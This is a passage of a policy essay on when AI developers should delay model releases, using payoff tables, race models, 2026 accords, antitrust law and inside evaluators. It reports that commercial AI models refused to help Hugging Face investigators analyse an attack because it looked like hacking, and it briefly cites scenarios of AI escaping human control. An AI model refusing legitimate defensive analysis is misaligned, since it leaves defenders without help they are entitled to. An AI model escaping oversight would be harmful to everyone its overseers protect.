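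Whether the developer can withdraw the model also matters. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires wider use of a technology, from learning by waiting. In its model, nobody can reverse an increase in use. Moving slowly therefore has option value, because the developer can still stop at a low level of use if bad news arrives.

Suppose the developer in the example releases its model at once, runs the perfect retest while customers use it, and withdraws it for the rest of the planned delay if the alarm proves true. If harm builds up evenly, a third of the preventable harm happens before the withdrawal. If withdrawing the model also causes customers no extra trouble, this plan is worth 2.9, slightly more than pausing for the retest. But if more than 44% of the preventable harm happens before the withdrawal, pausing is better. A developer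 that publishes its model's weights cannot withdraw them, so it should retest before release.

### What does the time buy, and who has to wait?

The calculations so far assume that a completed delay prevents all the harm except what rivals would cause anyway. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that delay helps only if safety research reduces the danger during the extra time, and that nobody has measured how quickly it does so. Gan's example, which concerns AI escaping human control, uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the danger halves every 2.9 months if a developer devotes all its computing power to safety research.

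At that rate, a six-week delay would remove about 28% of the danger. Even with no rivals, it would prevent only 5.6 of the 20 units of expected harm, less than the 8 units lost by delaying. A developer that needs six weeks to finish a nearly complete filter might remove far more of the danger.

*r* also differs between attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who may steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunists, who depend on easy public access. Suppose sophisticated attackers would cause 60 of the 100 units of harm and could cause 90% of their share with other models, while opportunists would cause the other 40 and could cause 40% of theirs with other models. The average *r* is still 0.7, but 24 of the 30 units that the delay can prevent come from opportunists. A filter that stops casual misuse might prevent most of this harm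 without a delay.

Defenders are among those who have to wait, and their losses belong in *C*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack. Those models refused because the material looked like hacking, so the investigators ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Commey calculates that restricting a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

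A developer that delays a public release can lose less ground by giving defenders the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which defenders have to find a flaw, write and test a patch, and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Releasing the model to both sides at once keeps the attackers' advantage, whereas early access gives defenders a head start. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. In the paper, early access for defenders was the best policy across the range of abilities tested, but those abilities were estimates from a panel of language models.

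The head start helps only if defenders install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need three months on average and attackers a year, and each side's chance of finishing, if it hasn't already finished, stays constant from week to week. Defenders then have about a 35% chance of finishing before both the attackers and the release if the head start lasts six weeks, and about 65% if it lasts four months.

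Rivals may also change their plans because of the delay. In the example, the full delay breaks even when *r* is 0.6. If rivals respond by improving their safeguards, and *r* falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the delay gains 2 instead of losing 2. If they rush out weaker models, and *r* rises to 0.8, the delay loses 4. A developer can't learn from its own tests which response to expect.

### Whose losses count?

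A company can overstate the harm of a delay by counting sales that move to equally careful rivals as a loss to society. Suppose 6 of the 8 units in *C* are such sales and the other 2 are real losses to society, such as work that customers could not do. With *r* at 0.7, the full delay loses the company 2 but gains society 4. The break-even chance is 27% for the company and less than 7% for society.

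The company may also bear little of the harm. If it bore only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and a worse reputation, it would weigh at most 3 units of prevented loss against the 8 units it would lose by delaying. It would then release the model even if certain of the danger.

Commey also warns of the opposite mistake, restricting a model when this does nothing for security. A company that earns money from controlled access has a reason to do this because it keeps customers dependent on its service.

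### The costs of both errors in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a drug that is useless or harmful, or by delaying one that works. The usual standard for clinical trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving a treatment that has no effect. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used data on the burden of each disease to calculate the limit that would minimise the expected harm from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best limit was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%. An AI developer that used one standard of proof for every danger would likewise be too cautious about some and too lax about others.

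A law that let drug companies pay the FDA for faster decisions shows how difficult such estimates are. Economists put the benefits of faster approvals between 1998 and 2005 at $14 billion to $31 billion. They estimated the harm from dangerous drugs separately, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, and attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004.

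A later calculation, based instead on patients' medical records, estimated about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths at a cost of $32 billion to $232 billion, more than the entire benefit of the faster approvals. This comparison may blame the law for too much, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway, and an FDA official disputed the estimate of deaths. Still, one bad estimate of the harm from one drug could change whether years of decisions seem worthwhile. AI developers have no comparable records of the harm their models would do.

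Intuition may not be a good substitute for the calculation. de Rooij and colleagues report that most doctors said they would treat suspected tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20% to 50%, whereas calculations put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about harm from a treatment they gave than about harm from a disease they left untreated. A company's managers may have a similar bias against delay, since they would see lost sales immediately but might never learn that their model had helped an attacker.

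### Which inputs could a company bend?

Developers can measure parts of every input, but each also includes a guess.

| Input | What a developer can measure | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the chance that the alarm is true | Test results, compared with those of a model known to be dangerous | Whether success in the tests carries over to real attacks |
| *H*, the harm at stake | Damage from similar attacks in the past | How much more damage the model would enable |
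| *r*, the share rivals would cause anyway | The abilities and filters of models on sale | Unreleased models, and how soon each kind of attacker finds a substitute |
| *C*, the cost of the delay | Sales, cancellations and the time a retest takes | Sales without the delay, and whether the lost ground makes AI less safe |
| The protection the delay buys | A filter's performance before and after | The value of more general safety research |

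In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate *H* for cyberattacks at about $68 billion of added expected harm a year if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from a figure of $500 billion of cybercrime a year, which comes from outside research and has a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other main inputs, including how many attacks the model would add and how well access controls work, are their own illustrative guesses. They found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

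The cyber harm comes to about $7.8 billion in six weeks if it builds up evenly. If a six-week delay costs $1 billion and no rival has a comparable model, the break-even chance is 13%. It rises to 64% at the low end of the range for cybercrime and falls to 6% at the high end. Anterola and colleagues warn against using their figures for release decisions, and this spread alone is a good reason to follow that warning.

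A company can get the answer it wants by biasing each of its estimates slightly. Suppose its honest estimates are *H* = 100, *p* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *C* = 8. The full delay is worth 2, so the company should wait. If it shifts each estimate by 10% in the direction that favours release, to *H* = 90, *p* = 0.18, *r* = 0.55 and *C* = 8.8, the delay appears to lose 1.5. An outsider would find it hard to call any one of the four shifted estimates unreasonable.

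A short retest is still worthwhile on the same biased figures. A perfect retest that takes a third of the delay is worth 3.3, so the company would have to distort its estimates much more to justify releasing the model without one.

### What should a company record before it cites competition?

European rules already require some companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a release. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that guidance on turning a risk analysis into such a case is underdeveloped. A company that wants to rely on competition should at least record:

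- its estimates of *p*, *H*, *r* and *C*, with a range and the evidence for each, and any changes it made after seeing the test results
- which rival models it tested, what they could do, and how well their safeguards worked
- how soon each group of attackers and defenders could get a comparable model if the company waited
- how much of *C* is its own lost revenue, and how the rest would harm other people
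- why a short retest, a filter or early access for defenders would not be enough
- how far each estimate would have to move to reverse the decision.

Commey adds that the company should state in advance what would make it reconsider, such as the release of new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that users are removing its safeguards, or a failure to deliver promised protections. If the company's case depends on a rival's model that isn't out yet, it should record when it expects the release. If that date passes without a release, the company should lower its estimate of *r* and decide again whether to restrict or withdraw its own model.

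## Why do developers not simply agree to wait?

Two developers who would rather both wait than both release have an obvious reason to agree to wait. But each may gain by breaking the agreement, or may fear that the other will break it.

### When a promise is enough, and when it isn't

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model that produced a worrying test result. Each can release now or wait for better safeguards. The table uses invented numbers to show what each developer gains, with A's figure first.

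| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A releases** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and nothing by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't solve the problem unless somebody enforces it, because A would gain 2 by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

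Now suppose that customers or courts make anyone who releases an unsafe model lose 3.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to wait if B waits, but still prefers to release if B releases. Once both are waiting, neither wants to stop, so no further threat is needed. A needs assurance, meaning a good reason to believe that B is waiting too. With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will.

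Which situation the developers are in depends on the size of the penalty. A developer does better by releasing if the penalty is below 2 and by waiting if it is above 4, whatever its rival does. Between 2 and 4, a larger penalty reduces how confident A must be that its rival will wait, from 75% with a penalty of 2.5 to 25% with a penalty of 3.5.

A penalty that applies only when a model does harm deters a developer less if the developer doubts the alarm. If A thinks its alarm has a 20% chance of being true, the expected penalty falls from 3 to 0.6, and A is back in the prisoner's dilemma. Developers will therefore find it hardest to cooperate when evaluation results are ambiguous.

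The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be sure that all of them will wait. If developer A thinks each rival is 80% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all of them wait is 51% with three rivals and 41% with four.

### How a race uses up safety

Besides waiting or not waiting, real developers can release with somewhat weaker safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first very powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

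If all the teams know one another's capabilities and care only about winning safely themselves, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead picks a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up could drop its own safety to zero and overtake it.

Solving the model for capabilities between 0 and 2 gives these chances of disaster:

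| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk because the leader is usually less far ahead of the runner-up. Information about where teams stand also raises it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows a small cut in safety will put it in front. A team that doesn't know its position might cut safety and gain nothing, since it could already be winning or be too far behind to catch up.

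The danger falls if teams don't much mind losing to a careful rival. (In that case, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only your own, though knowing nobody's is still safest.) A company that sees a rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster will take bigger risks to prevent it, which is a reason to worry about the common belief among AI companies that their competitors can't be trusted.

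The model has a single race with one winner, whereas companies release new AI models every few months and can recover from second place. Teams in the model also learn only about capability, never about how careful other teams are being, which a developer in the assurance game needs to know.

### What makes cooperation more likely?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out five conditions that favour cooperation. Each corresponds to something in the payoff tables.

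| Condition | Meaning for a delay | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer expects its rival to wait | The chance that B waits |
| Shared upside | Waiting together is worth a lot | The 6 |
| Low exposure | Waiting alone loses little | The 0 |
| Low advantage | Releasing alone gains little | The 8, or the 5 after the penalty |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both release | The 4, or the 1 after the penalty |

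Some of the reasons developers don't agree to wait depend on beliefs that can be wrong. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest correcting such mistakes, for example when companies overestimate how much their interests conflict or focus unduly on who is ahead instead of how well everyone does.

Developers can also limit how much they risk by waiting in short steps. Suppose two companies plan a six-week delay but renew it each week, and each continues only if the other does. If one stops waiting, the other falls about one week behind instead of six. This works better with a penalty for releasing. Without one, each company is tempted to stop waiting in the last week, and if both expect that, they are tempted to stop the week before as well.

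A conditional promise requires good information about the rival. Anthropic's promise in Appendix A to match careful competitors applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. If every company demands that much evidence before it commits to anything, no company will commit first.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers share a market in proportion to their speed at each stage of a race. Developing safely is slower and costs more, but if an unsafe developer is found out, its rival gets the whole market. Suppose the market is worth 12, safety costs 1, and an unsafe developer is twice as fast as a safe one. Ignoring any prize for finishing first, two safe developers get 5 each. If one switches to unsafe work, it gets 8 if nobody notices and nothing otherwise. Switching is therefore more profitable on average only if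 the chance of being found out is below 37.5%.

People may cut corners even when the gamble itself doesn't appeal to them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment where pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices, so participants' attitudes to risk alone could not explain the results. The result suggests that a developer may find it easier to keep waiting if it sees its rival waiting early on, although a company's board has more time to think than a participant in an experiment.

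In that experiment, the risk fell on whoever took it, and *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier paper on AI races, made the same assumption. But an AI catastrophe would also hurt the developers who had been careful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that share the danger but compete for a commercial prize. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI systems more capable.

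A company in this model slows down only if one more month of delay removes enough danger. If a single rule covered all three companies, they would accept the extra month if it cut the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which would offset what they lose by being paid later. A company racing the other two demands a cut of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and because waiting loses it ground in the contest for the prize. That lost ground accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

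| Number of companies | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 points | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 points | 95% | 81% |

Gan also asks what happens if only one of the three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all of them. The other two cut their research only from 50% of computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, it would fall to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. The rivals do slow a little, whereas Karnofsky expects them to rush to take the place of a company that holds back. But this depends on the size of the prize. If it is somewhat smaller, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

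The 75% is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate of the real risk. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower that chance by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

### What a shared delay does to the weighing of an alarm

A developer can reasonably act on a much less certain alarm if rivals wait as well. In the earlier example of weighing an alarm, a full delay cost the developer 8 units, including 6 in sales that moved to rivals, and rivals would have caused 70% of the 100 units of harm anyway. The delay was worthwhile only if the alarm had at least a 27% chance of being true. If every rival waits too, the developer keeps those sales and nobody else causes the harm. The delay then costs 2 units and could prevent all 100, so a 2% chance is enough.

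An agreement to wait makes false alarms more common as well as less expensive for the companies. Developers acting together at a 2% threshold would delay many harmless models, and their customers would have no other supplier. A company that had fallen behind could also exaggerate a test result to hold up the leader. An agreement would therefore need an independent party to confirm alarms, and a date on which the delay would end if the alarm had not been confirmed.

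### Which rivals do the 2026 proposals reach?

In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work on AI signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Criminal Law Library Blog, they came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and other organisations. They asked governments to help develop the technical and institutional means of keeping future advances under human oversight, but did not ask anyone to halt research. Although they came from nearly all the major American companies, the signers could not commit their employers to anything. The letter is better understood as a way to build trust, because it showed each company's leaders how many of their rivals' staff wanted a slower pace.

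Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: evaluators working inside companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. A law Amodei outlined in November would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

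This waiting period targets the point where a lead is most likely to grow, when each new model speeds up work on its successor. It need not delay sales, so it would cost a developer less than a postponed release of the same length. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the proposed wait. Lotz reports that the company regards it as experimental. The trial can show whether such a rule is practical, but neither it nor Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next pretraining run binds the company's rivals.

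The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

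The signers accepted no limit on speed and no penalties, and they do not have to publish the audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up. Audits could still lead companies to put more into safety. In Gan's model, if all three companies raised safety research from 5% of their computing to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, with part of the benefit lost because they would race faster. With the same share for safety research and a common limit on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%.

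In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

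| Proposal | Whom it commits | Limit on speed | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | None, though signers want the means to set one | The companies themselves |
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Anthropic | Slight | Every rival |
| Amodei's proposed law | US developers, if Congress passes it | Yes | Chinese developers |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers |
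| Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries, voluntarily | None | Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments |

Some of the proposals commit several companies, but the only one that now limits speed commits only a single company. Amodei's proposed law would limit the speed of American developers, but it is still an outline.

### Are companies already free to slow down?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, thinks companies that want to slow down should do so and stop asking for something in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wants product liability, rather than a government approval system, to discipline developers. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In December, Axios reported that he had called Amodei's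 November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

Sacks is right that no law forces a company to release a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back. His answer works well if the developers are in an assurance game, where liability provides the penalty and they need only some confidence in one another, but it works badly if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company is free to wait but loses by doing so.

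A lot depends on how large the liability is. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and victims may never be able to trace an attack to a particular model. Constantin notes that Europe's strict product-liability rules start to apply on 9 December, which should soon provide some evidence. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, because he doubts that either is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

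The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. A rule that delays every company by the same amount keeps the leader in front, and Anthropic was arguably the leader when Amodei began calling for one. Karpf, who shares this suspicion, still favours regulation, whereas Sacks does not. A fixed licensing fee would hurt small companies most, but a wait before using a much stronger model for research would fall mainly on companies that have such a model, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, which a company trying to write its own rules would be unlikely to ask for.

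### Would China use the time to catch up?

Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead of China and that their main advantage is computing power. An American law would not directly slow a Chinese developer. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months, so a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of it if China did not slow down. Waiting after every major model could use up the whole lead within a few generations.

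That is probably too pessimistic. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. The project's researchers suggest that the United States could begin with its own rules and then try to extend them internationally. Amodei would also tighten chip export controls, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The effect on China would depend on how much of its progress comes from copying rather than its own research, which nobody has measured well.

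The two governments have started to cooperate a little. Amodei mentions a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which they set up during a state visit in September. Either government could use it to warn the other about an accident, but not to check whether the other is waiting.

Dozens of smaller projects are also outside any agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most are too far behind to matter in a six-week delay, but they would matter more if the leaders stopped for several years.

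### Is it legal for competitors to agree?

Under American antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is suspect, whatever the reason for it. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes the possible harm to paying subscribers.

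Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the consumers who sued built their case almost entirely from public statements. Amodei wrote in an essay that companies would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company was several weeks into joint work with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

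The case shows how awkward the law is for developers who need assurance that their rivals will also wait. To persuade a rival to wait, a company has to announce that it will wait if the others do, and the plaintiffs are using such announcements as evidence of an illegal agreement. No court has yet ruled on the plaintiffs' claim.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Even before the lawsuit, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had warned against unlawful collaboration on AI, as Semafor reported in April in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

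Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Several thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", judging an agreement by its actual effects on competition. Many wanted guidance from the authorities, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition.

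Another expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work was dangerous, and the Court rejected the defence. If this expert is right, a company could not justify a joint delay just by showing that the model was dangerous.

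Developers run less legal risk if they cooperate on how to test models or protect their weights than if they agree on release dates. A law that required the wait would be safer still, because each company would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement with its competitors. That is a good argument for legislation even if all the leading companies already want to slow down.

### How could a developer see that its rival is waiting?

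Published reports provide weak assurance. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", in a passage of his September essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). His remedy is to give outside evaluators permanent access, which *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September. The evaluators had begun work by November.

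An evaluator with an employee's access could check whether a training run had started, what the company's computers were doing, and who was using an unreleased model. It could then tell rivals only whether the company was still waiting.

Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is waiting, which is too low for A to wait in the assurance game. An evaluator inside B then reports that B is waiting. If the evaluator would report this 95% of the time when B is waiting and 10% of the time when B is not, A should raise its estimate to 86%. The effect is larger with three rivals. Similar reports from inside all three would raise the chance that they are all waiting from about 6% to 64%.

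A report this short also does not reveal how capable a model is, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds that this kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous. It gives competitors little commercial information, although developers would still be wise to get the authorities' approval first or to send the reports through a government agency.

By admitting evaluators first, Anthropic has given OpenAI and Google a better reason to wait without getting one in return, because its evaluators tell it nothing about its rivals. If the companies are in the assurance game, that may be enough to persuade its rivals to wait. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a rival that learns Anthropic is waiting can release its own model, and only a penalty would stop it.

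The evaluators must also be hard to deceive. A company could rent computers elsewhere or restart a run between inspections, and Gan notes that a company still benefits from advancing in secret when everyone else complies. Frequent checks limit that benefit, since a company inspected every week could get only about a week ahead before its rivals found out. Chinese developers have no similar arrangement, so for now an American company would have to judge their restraint from the models they release.
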